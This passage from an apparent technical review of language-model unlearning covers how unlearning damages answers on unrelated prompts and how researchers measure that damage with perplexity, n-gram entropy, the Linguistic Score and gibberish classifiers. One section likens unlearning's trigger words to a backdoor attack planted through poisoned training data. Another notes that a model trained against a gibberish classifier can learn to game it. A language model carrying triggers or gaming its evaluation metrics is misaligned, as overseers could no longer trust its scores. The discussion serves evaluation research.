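The last column shows the address the models were supposed to forget. Across all questions, switching to bfloat16 lowered the rate of successful forgetting by 9.7% for gradient ascent and 18.2% for NPO.

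## Broken text on unrelated prompts

The models that looped on "at" were answering questions about people they should have forgotten, but unlearning can also break answers on unrelated subjects. Forget answers share function words and stock phrasing with ordinary text, so training a model to make whole answers less likely also weakens it on other questions of the same form. A name in the forget set may also have several meanings. "Challenger" is a space shuttle, a car and part of the name of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific, so unlearning one can damage answers about the others. Two texts that share few words may still have similar activations, and training that changes the activations for one then changes them for the other. Long or forceful training can also change the weights used for all text, until the model's output changes on every subject.

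SUITE, a benchmark by Peleg and colleagues, has questions that roughly separate these routes. For each of four real topics, it lists 25 facts to forget and several kinds of retain questions, which the model should still answer correctly. In one experiment, they unlearned the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster from Llama 3.2 using deliberately narrow data, in which every forget question named Challenger and the retain questions covered only neighbouring topics, such as other space missions. The table shows the percentage of SUITE's retain questions that each model then answered correctly. JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, trains the model to refuse.

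| Model | General knowledge | Same form as a forget question, other subject | Contains a forget word, other subject | About the shuttle, but not the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 36 | 70 | 44 |
| GradDiff | 64 | 6 | 42 | 0 |
| NPO | 85 | 26 | 58 | 16 |
| PDU | 87 | 20 | 64 | 12 |
| RMU | 84 | 34 | 56 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 87 | 36 | 70 | 0 |

GradDiff lost accuracy in every column, including general knowledge, which suggests that the whole model drifted. PDU kept its general knowledge but lost 16 points on questions such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres, which has the same form as a question about the shuttle's flight. RMU was hardly affected by the form of a question, but it lost 14 points when a question contained a forget word.

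These scores measure correct answers, so they do not separate broken text from fluent errors. For example, three models gave responses that all count as wrong when asked when the shuttle first flew: the JensUn++ model politely refused, the NPO model wrote a readable paragraph with the wrong year, and the GradDiff model produced muddled text about 2011.

### A spelling question about "Challenger"

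To see the damage in the models' output, Peleg and colleagues put ten harmless questions containing "Challenger" to the models trained on the narrow data. One was "In the word Challenger, what is the first letter to make a second appearance?" The original model correctly answered "L".

The RMU model wrote "Answer turn in the" and then repeated "Answer" to the end. GradDiff began "S The 1st and the last letter are the same" and went on listing pairs of positions. The other methods gave readable but mostly wrong answers. NPO chose "C" and PDU chose "E". JensUn, the predecessor of JensUn++, trains a model to reply "No idea" to forget prompts. Here, the JensUn model answered that no letter appears twice.

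RMU produced gibberish on all ten questions when "Challenger" was capitalised. When Peleg and colleagues wrote it in lower case, RMU gave plausible answers to all ten, though many were incorrect. The two spellings are different tokens, and the forget questions used the capitalised one. GradDiff gave badly degraded answers with either spelling. JensUn inserted "No" into six of its ten answers to the capitalised questions, sometimes as "NoNoNo", and into two of its answers to the lower-case ones. NPO seldom wrote gibberish, but it twice mentioned the Challenger disaster unprompted, and on the question about the carmaker it kept correcting itself with "but actually the correct answer is".

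Peleg and colleagues conclude that the RMU model had learned a filter tied to the capitalised word. Its failures on real forget questions support this conclusion. The model revealed only 4% of the 25 facts when questions named Challenger, but 80% when the researchers added questions that left the name out, such as one about "the disaster of January 1986".

### Forget words as triggers

Dang and colleagues explain this kind of sensitivity by comparing unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data so that a trigger word makes the model produce an output the attacker chose. In RMU, the forget set corresponds to the poisoned data, and the random vector corresponds to the chosen output. Although nobody intends to plant a trigger, the model learns to link words in the forget set to that vector, and a harmless question containing one of those words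 also activates the link.

They model the effect as noise, much as in the random-logit argument for RMU. A forget word in a harmless question shifts the question's activation by a small random vector with variance $\eta$, which randomly shifts the output. The larger $\eta$ is, the more often the model should answer wrongly. Dang and colleagues expected a longer RMU target vector to increase these errors, and accuracy did fall as they lengthened it.

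The main experiment used MMLU questions in which one wrong option, chosen at random, was replaced with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in WMDP's forget texts. Three versions of representation misdirection reduced the original Zephyr's accuracy by 23.3% on average, and RMU itself reduced it by 19.0%. Six combinations of preference-based methods with retain losses reduced it by 43.3% on average, and NPO with a KL term reduced it by 50.9%.

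This ranking seems to contradict Peleg and colleagues' finding that RMU models wrote far more gibberish than NPO models, but the tests differ. An NPO model can choose the wrong option in an exam and still write good sentences. The noise model also explains wrong choices better than it explains an answer that just repeats "Answer", since a small random shift would not normally ruin every word that follows.

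Their remedy, random noise augmentation (RNA), changes the retain term. It adds a little random noise, with variance $\nu$, to the frozen original model's activations at one layer, so the model in training learns to match slightly blurred targets. The aim is to make the difference between a forget word and any other word less sharp. Dang and colleagues estimate the probability that a model trained this way fully cancels the harm from a forget word as

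$$P \approx \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left((1+\rho)\sqrt{\nu/\eta}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the length of the loss gradient with respect to the activation for the altered question, which contains the forget word, divided by its length for the clean question. It compares how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the activation with and without that word. If the two kinds of noise have equal variance and the gradients have equal length, $P$ is about 0.35. Making the added noise four times as large raises $P$ only to 0.42, and $P$ can never exceed one half.

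RNA recovered an average of 66.3% of the lost accuracy for representation misdirection and 51.7% for the preference-based methods. Recovery ranged from 18.5% for one version of NPO to 91.4% for a version of direct preference optimization, and for RMU it was 34.2%. Scores on WMDP and the unaltered MMLU stayed stable. Accuracy on the altered questions fell again when the noise exceeded a certain amount. Dang and colleagues did not measure how often the models wrote nonsense, so it is unknown whether RNA would have repaired the answer to the spelling question.

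### Hazardous text before a harmless question

A harmless question can also appear next to a whole passage on the forgotten subject. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RA²* by placing a WMDP question and its answer before an MMLU question and scoring only the answer to the MMLU question. They also repeated the "SARS-CoV-2" test. The table gives Zephyr's accuracy, averaged over ten training runs. Guessing would score 25%. RMU-LAT is a version of RMU with adversarial training.

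| Model | Plain MMLU | One option replaced by "SARS-CoV-2" | WMDP question placed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 27.0 | 26.2 | 25.6 |
| GradDiff | 50.8 | 47.3 | 27.1 |
| RMU | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 |

The original model did slightly better with "SARS-CoV-2" among the options, probably because that option is easy to rule out. The RMU and RMU-LAT models scored almost as well as the original on the plain exam, but their accuracy fell to chance or close to it after a WMDP question.

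Ling and colleagues also had models write out their answers to 500 questions of each altered kind, using greedy decoding and at most 32 tokens. They counted an answer as degenerate if it was empty, extremely short or highly repetitive.

| Model | Degenerate answers with "SARS-CoV-2" | Degenerate answers after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 100% |
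| GradDiff | 100% | 100% |
| RMU | 0% | 0% |
| RMU-LAT | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| RA² | 0.2% | 0% |

GradDiff's 100% probably reflects general collapse rather than a reaction to the hazardous text, because it also scored zero on truthful written answers to ordinary questions. It still answered half of the plain exam correctly, though.

RMU's 0% understates the damage, because the count misses answers that are varied nonsense or about another subject. When Ling and colleagues asked which pigment makes plants green, the RMU model answered "Chlorophyll". When they added a note saying that the prompt came from a biosecurity review, it wrote "This is a saaaa". With the same kind of note before a question about which blood cells carry oxygen, it wrote about "a group of people who, in 2019, were involved in three Serous accidents". The damage does show up when RMU's answers are compared with the original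 model's. On ROUGE-L, where 100 means identical wording, RMU's answers after WMDP questions scored 28.0 and RA²'s scored 43.7.

RA² stands for retain-anchored attraction. Ling and colleagues argue that RMU harms neighbouring questions because its random target lies far from any activation that the upper layers can use. Their method picks a target near the activations of ordinary text:

1. Collect the activations that Wikipedia text produces at one layer, which is layer 7 in Zephyr, and choose 5,000 that are well spread out. These are the anchors, and training keeps updating them with further Wikipedia text.
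2. For each token of forget text, find the three nearest anchors.
3. Train the token's activation to point towards those anchors, giving the closest the most weight.
4. At the next layer, train the activations of Wikipedia text to stay where they were in the original model.

With $h$ the forget activation, $r_j$ the anchors and $\alpha_j$ their weights, which add up to 1, step 3 minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{attr}} = \sum_j \alpha_j\left(1 - \cos(h, r_j)\right)$$

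The clearest evidence for their argument comes from a run with this loss reversed, which pushes forget activations away from the anchors with the same strength. The reversed model forgot about as much as normal RA², answering 29.3% of the WMDP questions correctly against 30.6%, and the two scored nearly the same on plain MMLU. But with one option replaced by "SARS-CoV-2", accuracy was 24.9% for the reversed model and 57.2% for the normal one. The direction in which training pushes forget activations can therefore determine whether the model can still answer questions that mention a related term, and plain MMLU does not show the difference.

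RA² reduces the damage but does not remove it. After a WMDP question, Zephyr still lost 13.7 points compared with the original model, and the newer Qwen3-8B lost 22.4. The RA² model answered the question about blood cells correctly but repeated parts of words, writing that the cells "containtain hemoglobin, a proteintein".

### Damage to general text

Drift of the whole model is easiest to see on text unrelated to the forget set. In *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) removed facts from two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used two sets of about 20,000 facts each and one of 332,036 facts from Wikipedia. They then measured log perplexity, the average prediction loss per token, on 1,000 samples from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

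SeUL is a variant of gradient ascent that raises the loss only on selected spans of each text. MEMIT and LaW are editing methods, which change a few weight matrices believed to store facts. MEMIT rewrites each fact so that the model ends the text where the answer would come. LaW looks for the weight change that most disturbs a layer's output on the unwanted facts while limiting changes to its output on other text.

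| Model | Facts | Original | SeUL | MEMIT | LaW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | zsRE (19,086) | 2.66 | 2.69 | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| GPT2-XL | CounterFactual (20,877) | 2.66 | 10.82 | 2.70 | 2.73 |
| GPT2-XL | Wikipedia (332,036) | 2.66 | 96.95 | 2.72 | 2.75 |
| GPT-J | zsRE (19,086) | 2.31 | 2.34 | 2.31 | 2.32 |
| GPT-J | CounterFactual (20,877) | 2.31 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.35 |
| GPT-J | Wikipedia (332,036) | 2.31 | 121.94 | 2.37 | 2.42 |

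Uniform guessing over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a log perplexity of 10.82, the same as GPT2-XL's after SeUL removed the CounterFactual facts. A log perplexity of 121.94 means the model gives the correct next token an average probability of about one in $10^{53}$, so it is confidently wrong about ordinary web text.

The editing methods kept GPT-J more stable than SeUL did but made it forget less. On the Wikipedia facts that GPT-J had originally known, accuracy fell to 0.04% under SeUL, 13.9% under LaW and 25.4% under MEMIT. Wang and colleagues blame the collapse on large updates without proper regularisation. The damage did not depend only on the number of facts. In the CounterFactual run, SeUL left GPT-J fluent but still able to answer 54% of the facts.

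### Which retain data limit the spread

The narrow data in the Challenger experiment contained no harmless uses of the word. Peleg and colleagues repeated the training with the full SUITE data, which add questions about the shuttle itself, questions in the same form as the forget questions, harmless uses of forget words, more distant topics and general knowledge. They tested on questions not used in training. The original model answered 51.1% of all retain questions correctly.

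| Method | Retain accuracy, narrow data | Retain accuracy, full data |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn++ | 47.1 | 50.5 |

GradDiff recovered most of its loss, and NPO recovered none. Peleg and colleagues then removed one kind of retain question at a time, though only for JensUn++. Leaving out the same-form questions caused a 2.0-point loss, compared with 0.5 for general knowledge and 1.0 for harmless uses of forget words. They call training on harmless uses essential, yet without it the score on held-out questions of that kind rose from 62% to 68%. They attribute this to the questions about the shuttle, which also contain "Challenger", so the word still appears in a context the model should keep. The effect on RMU, the method most sensitive to the word, is untested.

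A stronger retain term also helps, but protecting neighbouring questions takes a higher weight than protecting general knowledge. Without the retain term, Ling and colleagues' RA² model scored 26.8% on plain MMLU. A weight of 80 brought that score back to 55.3%, but accuracy after a WMDP question was still only 29.3%. Raising that to 43.0% took a weight of 260.

The amount of retain text seems to matter less than its content. Ling and colleagues cut their Wikipedia examples from 500 to 25, repeating them to keep the training length the same. Plain MMLU accuracy fell only from 56.6% to 56.0%, and accuracy after a WMDP question rose from 41.8% to 51.8%. They do not report how much hazardous knowledge these models kept, and weaker forgetting alone could explain the rise.

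Even with the full SUITE data, unlearning damages some knowledge close to the forgotten subject. Peleg and colleagues unlearned all four topics in succession, then asked about other facts about the same people and things. The original Llama 3.2 answered 44.0% of these questions correctly, compared with 38.7% after unlearning with JensUn++, 30.7% with PDU and 17.3% with GradDiff. When asked which college friend had travelled to India with Steve Jobs, whose medical history was among the topics to forget, the GradDiff model repeated the word "space", which fits the Challenger topic it had unlearned first.

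## Measuring damage with perplexity and word statistics

A reader can easily tell that "space space space" doesn't answer a question about Steve Jobs. Unlearning experiments produce thousands of answers, though, so researchers usually start with statistics that a program can compute. Perplexity is the most common, and papers use the word for two different measurements.

Text perplexity measures how poorly the unlearned model predicts a fixed text, such as a Wikipedia article. Output perplexity measures how poorly a chosen model predicts an answer that the unlearned model wrote. High text perplexity on ordinary writing is a sign of damage. Output perplexity is harder to interpret, because broken answers can score very high or very low.

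Papers disagree about whether higher or lower perplexity is better. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) count higher perplexity on the material to be forgotten as a success, while Xu and colleagues count lower perplexity of the answers to prompts about material to be forgotten as an improvement.

### How well the damaged model predicts a fixed text

Maharjan and Liu made Llama 3 unlearn information about real people. Its perplexity on that material rose from 2.5 to 48 billion after gradient ascent and to 6,731 after NPO with a KL term. Perplexity on a separate check of general ability rose from 4.7 to 57.5 after gradient ascent and to 82.3 after NPO. The NPO model therefore did worse on the general check, although its perplexity on the forgotten material was seven million times lower.

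A model can reach a perplexity of 48 billion by being confident in the wrong tokens, even though uniform guessing over Llama 3's vocabulary would give only about 128,000. When one token has nearly all the probability, the loss on any other token is roughly the gap between their logits, which gradient ascent keeps widening. An average gap of 11.8 gives a perplexity of 128,000, and a gap of 24.6 gives 48 billion.

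Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, divide the unlearned model's text perplexity by the original model's. For a collection of texts $C$, with $\theta$ the original model and $\theta'$ the unlearned one, the ratio is

$$\text{PPL-ratio}(C) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\theta'}(C)}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\theta}(C)}$$

They compute it on the forget texts, texts from the same fields whose content the model should keep, and Wikipedia text. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 after unlearning WMDP's hazardous knowledge.

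| Method | Forget texts | Related texts | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | $10^4$ | $10^2$ | 1.0 |
| Adaptive RMU | $10^5$ | $10^5$ | 1.0 |
| Direct preference optimization | $10^{31}$ | $10^{28}$ | 1.0 |
| NPO | $10^{31}$ | $10^{30}$ | 1.1 |
| GradDiff | $10^{72}$ | $10^{70}$ | $10^2$ |
| Gradient ascent | $10^{72}$ | $10^{70}$ | $10^3$ |

A ratio of $10^{72}$ means that the average loss per token rose by 166 nats. A model that only lacked the facts would still predict most of the grammar and common words, so its perplexity would rise far less. RMU's ratio is much smaller, but if the original model's perplexity was around 10, RMU raised it to about 100,000, close to that of uniform guessing.

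NPO barely changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text, but it damaged predictions on related texts about neighbouring subjects almost as badly as on the forget texts. Ataee and Triantafillou classify methods by how much unlearning changes the sensitivity of the loss to each weight, and use the ratio only as a supplementary fluency check.

A model with a ratio near 1 may still write poorly. Perplexity is computed with the correct preceding words at every position, but a model writing an answer has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. Wikipedia text may also contain few of the words that trigger the damage, such as "Challenger" for RMU.

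### How predictable the damaged model's answers are

Xu and colleagues measured output perplexity on TOFU after making Llama 2 unlearn 10% of the benchmark's authors. They used 200 forget prompts and 200 retain prompts, and GPT-4o rated the fluency of each answer from 1 to 5. The table also includes their Linguistic Score, a combined measure where higher is better.

| Model | Forget: perplexity | Forget: Linguistic Score | Forget: fluency | Retain: perplexity | Retain: Linguistic Score | Retain: fluency |
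|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.00 | 0.11 | 4.88 | 19.40 | 0.10 | 4.99 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 2.84 | 0.02 | 1.03 | 7.10 | 0.03 | 2.05 |
| Gradient ascent, KL term | 2.85 | 0.02 | 1.03 | 2.89 | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| NPO, retain training | over $10^7$ | $9 \times 10^{-8}$ | 1.25 | over $10^8$ | $1 \times 10^{-8}$ | 3.80 |
| NPO, KL term | over $10^9$ | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 3.76 | over $10^8$ | $6 \times 10^{-9}$ | 3.60 |
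| ReLearn | 29.42 | 0.08 | 4.76 | 20.24 | 0.10 | 4.99 |

Gradient ascent reduced the perplexity of the model's answers to forget prompts to one sixth of its earlier value, but GPT-4o gave those answers almost the lowest possible rating. Lower perplexity therefore doesn't always mean better writing.

Loops get low perplexity even when an undamaged model does the scoring. If the text is "keen" repeated 128 times, the model might give the first "keen" a probability of one in a million, the second 0.01, the third 0.5, and every later one 0.95. The average loss would be 0.20 and the perplexity about 1.2. A longer loop would have an even lower perplexity.

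NPO's values have the opposite problem. GPT-4o rated the fluency of one NPO model's retain answers at 3.80, which seems inconsistent with a perplexity above 100 million. The averaging may explain this. Perplexity uses a geometric average within an answer, but Xu and colleagues then took an ordinary average across answers, which a single extreme value can dominate. If 199 answers had a perplexity of 20 and one had a perplexity of 2 billion, the average would be about 10 million. A one-token answer reaches 2 billion if the scoring model gives that token a probability of one in 2 billion. One such answer would barely change the median. The published averages cannot show whether a few answers or most of them were extreme, but the fluency rating suggests a few.

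### Which model did the scoring

Xu and colleagues define perplexity as "the confidence of the model in generating text", which suggests that each model scored its own answers. Their reported values rule out the simplest version, in which the model also sees the question. The original model had memorised TOFU and reproduced its forget answers almost word for word, with an overlap of 0.98 out of 1, so its perplexity with the question in view should have been near 1 instead of 17. The NPO values do not fit either, because Xu and colleagues sampled only from the five most likely tokens, and a model would almost never write a token with a probability of one in ten million.

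The figures also do not fit a single undamaged model scoring every answer. When asked about the parents of a fictitious author, Sanna Kaarina Laaksonen, the original model and the ReLearn model wrote exactly the same sentence, but its perplexity is 16.62 for the original and 17.72 for ReLearn. One scorer reading only the answer would have given both the same value.

The most likely explanation is that each model scored its own answer without being given the question. This is an inference from the figures, but it explains both the 17.00 and the two values for the same sentence. If it is right, NPO's very high perplexities may partly reflect damage to the model's scoring, since a damaged model can assign a very low probability to a readable sentence when the question is missing.

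A damaged model can also give its own nonsense a low perplexity if it confidently predicts each of the unconnected tokens it writes. Scoring with an undamaged model avoids both problems, although loops still get a low perplexity.

### Entropy of word pairs and triples

N-gram entropy needs no scoring model, because it uses only the words of the answer. Let $f_n(g)$ be the share of a text's $n$-word sequences that are equal to $g$. The entropy for sequences of length $n$ is

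$$H_n = -\sum_g f_n(g)\,\log_2 f_n(g)$$

and the score is a weighted average for pairs (bigrams) and triples (trigrams):

$$S = w_2 H_2 + w_3 H_3, \qquad w_2 + w_3 = 1$$

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) call this score fluency in *RWKU*, and Peleg and colleagues use the same kind of measure for repetitiveness. Both groups compute it on answers to everyday requests from the public AlpacaEval set.

If a text is "keen" written 20 times, it has 19 word pairs and 18 triples, but all the pairs are the same, and so are all the triples. Both entropies are zero, and so is the score. If the text is instead 20 different words chosen at random, all 19 pairs differ, so $H_2 = \log_2 19 = 4.25$, and all 18 triples differ, so $H_3 = \log_2 18 = 4.17$. This word salad scores between 4.17 and 4.25, depending on the weights, and no 20-word text can score higher.

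$H_2$ is also low when a model repeats a whole sentence. Yuan and colleagues' NPO model repeated "The romance genre is not well-represented." Repeating this six-word sentence produces only six different pairs of adjacent words, so $H_2$ stays near $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ however long the loop runs. Sixty words without a repeated pair would have an $H_2$ of 5.88.

Short answers score low even when they are good, because they contain few word pairs and triples. The refusal "I do not know the answer." has five different pairs and four different triples, so it scores between 2.0 and 2.3, about half the score of the 20 random words.

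This probably affected the RWKU results. Jin and colleagues report scores in the hundreds, apparently because they multiplied by 100. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) gives 6.04 for a gradient-ascent model on the same measure. The original Llama 3 scored 705.8, and gradient ascent left it at 705.1. Fine-tuning the model to refuse questions about the forgotten people gave 588.1, the lowest score of any method, even though the refusal it was trained on is a well-formed sentence. If about a quarter of the answers to everyday requests had turned into that six-word refusal, the average would have fallen to about 583. Jin and colleagues suggest that this training may harm the model's ability to generate text, but the low score could come from either needless refusals or loops.

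Peleg and colleagues' results show the same weakness in a different way. They let the models write up to 1,000 tokens, which gives loops time to develop. They also had a language model compare 100 answers with the original model's, where a score of 50 means equal quality. The table shows selected runs from their search for good training settings, with entropy again multiplied by 100.

| Model | Learning rate | Entropy | Relative quality |
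|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.2 | – | 752 | – |
| RMU | $10^{-4}$ | 732 | 37.4 |
| SatImp | $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 563 | 37.2 |
| RMU | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 566 | 3.6 |
| NPO | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 209 | 9.4 |

SatImp and the more strongly trained RMU model have almost the same entropy, but the RMU model lost nearly every comparison and scored 23.5% on MMLU, about the level of guessing, while SatImp scored 58.6%. Conversely, the two models with a relative quality of about 37 differ in entropy by 169 points. A very low entropy, such as NPO's 209, is good evidence of looping, but a middling value could come from many kinds of text.

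The share of distinct tokens, which Yao and colleagues used to measure the loop on "Harry", is an even simpler measure. For the 20-word examples, it is 0.05 for the loop and 1.00 for the random words. Shuffling the words of a good answer doesn't change the share, so this measure cannot detect broken grammar. The share also falls as normal texts get longer, because words such as "the" recur, so it is only fair to compare answers of similar length.

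### The Linguistic Score

Xu and colleagues designed their Linguistic Score to catch what perplexity misses. They took two measures from research on the speech of people with Alzheimer's disease. For a text of $N$ words, $V$ of them different and $V_1$ occurring only once, these are

$$\text{Brunet's index: } \mathrm{BI} = N^{V^{-0.165}}, \qquad \text{Honoré's statistic: } \mathrm{HS} = \frac{100\log N}{1 - V_1/V}$$

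A richer vocabulary gives a lower Brunet's index and a higher Honoré's statistic. For "at" repeated 128 times, $V = 1$ and Brunet's index is 128, compared with about 6 to 8 for normal answers.

The Linguistic Score takes the logarithm of each measure, reverses the sign for perplexity and Brunet's index, and passes the results through the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The score is the harmonic mean of the three values. Since $\sigma(-\log a) = 1/(1+a)$, the formula simplifies to

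$$\mathrm{LS} = \frac{3}{3 + \mathrm{PPL} + \mathrm{BI} + 1/\mathrm{HS}}$$

Honoré's statistic therefore has almost no influence on the score. It was 1,331 for a normal answer and 441 for the loop on "at", so $1/\mathrm{HS}$ was about 0.001 and 0.002. The statistic matters only if it is close to zero. In practice the score depends on the sum of perplexity and Brunet's index, and mostly on the larger of the two.

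The next table applies this formula to individual answers from Xu and colleagues' experiments on KnowUnDo. Two are about how fans can contact an invented person, and two are about an invented writer's award nominations.

| Answer | Perplexity | Brunet's index | Linguistic Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model: the person's contact details | 7.43 | 8.34 | 0.160 |
| Gradient ascent: "at" 128 times | 1.22 | 128.0 | 0.023 |
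| Gradient ascent: "Besides the at at the Venice Lux" and so on | 2.09 | 35.89 | 0.073 |
| NPO: a readable sentence with one stray "at at" | 35.96 | 7.13 | 0.065 |

The loop correctly gets the lowest score, because Brunet's index outweighs its low perplexity. But the broken answer about Venice scores higher than the readable NPO answer, whose only serious fault is a repeated "at".

The score fails on the TOFU averages. On retain prompts, NPO with retain training scores $10^{-8}$, although GPT-4o rated its fluency at 3.80. Gradient ascent with retain training scores 0.03, about three million times as much, with a fluency rating of 2.05. NPO scores so low because the formula directly uses its average perplexity, which is enormous. Average perplexity also disagrees with fluency ratings for Gemma 2 on KnowUnDo. GPT-4o gave three NPO variants the same fluency rating on retain prompts, 4.88, but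 their average perplexities were 26, 277 and more than $10^{13}$.

The score can also miss real damage. After gradient ascent with a KL term, Gemma's forget answers had a Linguistic Score of 0.13, close to the original model's 0.16, but a fluency rating of 1.04. Their perplexity of 12.34 was ordinary, and so was the Brunet's index of about 8 that the formula implies. Short loops are one possible cause. The index of a one-word loop equals its length, so a word repeated eight times scores 8, the same as a well-written answer.

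### Which statistic catches which kind of damage

The table below compares the measures on the same three 20-word texts. The ordinary sentence is "The author was born in Kuwait and wrote novels about the sea, the desert and the people who crossed them."

| Statistic | "keen" 20 times | 20 different random words | Ordinary sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct words | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
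| N-gram entropy | 0 | 4.17 to 4.25 | 4.17 to 4.25 |
| Brunet's index (lower is richer) | 20 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Honoré's statistic | 300 | infinite | 2,400 |
| Perplexity under an undamaged model | low | very high | moderate |

All four word statistics detect the repetition loop, but none ranks the ordinary sentence above the random words. Only perplexity detects high-entropy gibberish, and it does so reliably only if the scoring model is undamaged. A sensible check therefore combines perplexity under an undamaged model with n-gram entropy or the share of distinct words, and compares both with the original model's values on answers of similar length.

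Perplexity alone could in principle flag both loops and gibberish if researchers looked for unusually low values as well as unusually high ones. Memorised text makes this test unreliable, because a model predicts it about as confidently as a loop. Averaging can also hide the damage, since a set of answers that is half loops and half gibberish can have a moderate average loss.

None of these measures detects broken meaning when the words are ordinary. For example, Yao and colleagues' model confused a businessman with President Lyndon B. Johnson in a sentence that repeats almost nothing and in which most words follow naturally from the ones before.

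## Gibberish classifiers, language model judges and human raters

A reader who knows the question sees at once that the sentence about President Johnson is wrong. To judge thousands of answers more as a reader would, researchers use small trained classifiers, large language models or, occasionally, people.

### The classifier behind Forget Fluency

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) presents a software framework that runs unlearning methods and scores them on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. One of its scores, Forget Fluency, measures whether a model still writes readable answers to forget prompts. It uses the classifier *autonlp-Gibberish-Detector-492513457*, which the user madhurjindal published on Hugging Face. The classifier is a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model with 67 million parameters, and it sorts English text into four classes.

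| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Even the single words mean nothing | "fdfer fgerfow2e0d qsqskdsd" |
| Word salad | Real words that mean nothing together | "22 madhur old punjab pickle chennai" |
| Mild gibberish | Errors of grammar or word sense that spoil the meaning | "Madhur study in a teacher" |
| Clean | A complete, meaningful sentence | "I love this website" |

The classifier gives each class a probability, and the four probabilities add up to 1. The probability of the clean class can then serve as a fluency score:

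$$F = p_{\text{clean}} = 1 - p_{\text{noise}} - p_{\text{salad}} - p_{\text{mild}}$$

A score of this kind does not measure how bad the text is. If the classifier gives one answer an 85% probability of noise and another an 85% probability of mild gibberish, neither can score above 0.15, although a reader could probably follow the second.

Dorna and colleagues scale Forget Fluency and TOFU's model utility by the original model's values, then combine them with a harmonic mean, which stays low when either part is low. A model with a scaled utility of 1 and a scaled fluency of 0.2 has an arithmetic mean of 0.6 but a harmonic mean of 0.33.

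In their comparison on TOFU, GradDiff had a combined score of 0.79. Neither part of the score can exceed 1, so by this measure GradDiff's fluency was at least 0.65 of the original model's. NPO had a combined score of 0.99, so its fluency was at least 0.98 of the original's.

The classifier also influenced which models entered the comparison. Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 tuning trials and chose the settings with the best harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, which includes fluency. Answers that the classifier wrongly accepts as clean could therefore affect both the choice of settings and the final ranking.

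### What the accuracy figure covers

The classifier's reported accuracy is 97.36%. *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), which uses the classifier on models that handle both images and text, cites this figure to support its gibberish score. But the figure comes from validation on the classifier's own dataset, not on answers from unlearned models. The developer built the tool to screen what people type into chatbots.

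The older blog post *Better Gibberish Detection with GPT-2* (2020) shows how much the choice of test text can matter. It uses the same four classes, though there is no evidence that the two projects share data. The clean text was sentences from Wikipedia. Shuffling their words made word salad, shuffling their characters made noise, and swapping one or two words made mild gibberish. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on this data classified random Wikipedia sentences with 100% accuracy. On handwritten examples, the best run got 10 of 11 right, but those examples had also been used to choose the training settings. Several other runs got none or one right.

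Even if the classifier's 97.36% accuracy carried over to unlearned models, it would be too low for measuring rare failures. With a 2.64% error rate, the classifier could misclassify up to 26 of every 1,000 normal answers. Peleg and colleagues' language model judge marked only about 4 in 1,000 of the original Llama 3.2's answers as gibberish. The classifier therefore could not distinguish a model that never breaks down from one that breaks down in 1% of its answers.

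The classifier also seems to err mostly by labelling valid text as gibberish. The security company Protect AI uses it to filter user input, and the company's documentation, *Gibberish Scanner*, warns that the classifier "sometimes overtriggers on valid text" by labelling it mild gibberish. The documentation advises users to raise the threshold or change which labels count as gibberish.

### Loops, short answers and refusals

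The class descriptions were written for varied text, but unlearned models often produce repetitive or blank output. By these descriptions, "at" repeated 128 times is word salad, because the word is real but the sequence means nothing. Repeated copies of "The romance genre is not well-represented." are harder to classify, because each copy is clean on its own and no class covers repetition. An answer made only of blank lines has no words to classify.

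Conversely, the classifier might count a short correct answer as less than clean, even when the original model would have given the same one. For example, "Dodge" correctly answers which carmaker produces the Challenger, but it isn't a complete sentence. SUITE encourages answers of this length by showing models questions with brief answers, such as "2" for the smallest prime number. Comparing the score with the original model's on the same prompts reduces this problem but does not remove it, because unlearning can change the length of answers.

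A gibberish classifier should count a refusal such as "Unfortunately, I cannot answer this question." as clean, because it is a complete sentence. A model that gives this reply to every prompt could therefore get an excellent fluency score. A model that answers a question about one person with a sensible sentence about another could too, because the classifier scores the answer without the question.

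These predictions are based on the class descriptions, and the trained network may not match them exactly. A direct test would compare the network's labels with human labels on a few hundred answers from unlearned models, including loops, one-word answers and refusals.

Training against the classifier is another risk. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) trains a model to write prompts that provoke bad answers from another model, with a penalty equal to the classifier's probability of gibberish. The penalty was "easy to optimize" for every method tested. If an unlearning method used the same penalty, the model might learn to score well on the classifier, and its Forget Fluency would then no longer be independent evidence of good writing.

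### Asking a language model

A language model can also act as a judge. The researcher prompts it with the answer (often with the question), the criteria and the form of the verdict, and it returns a label or a number. The criteria can be as specific as the researcher likes, so they can include explicit rules for refusals and loops.

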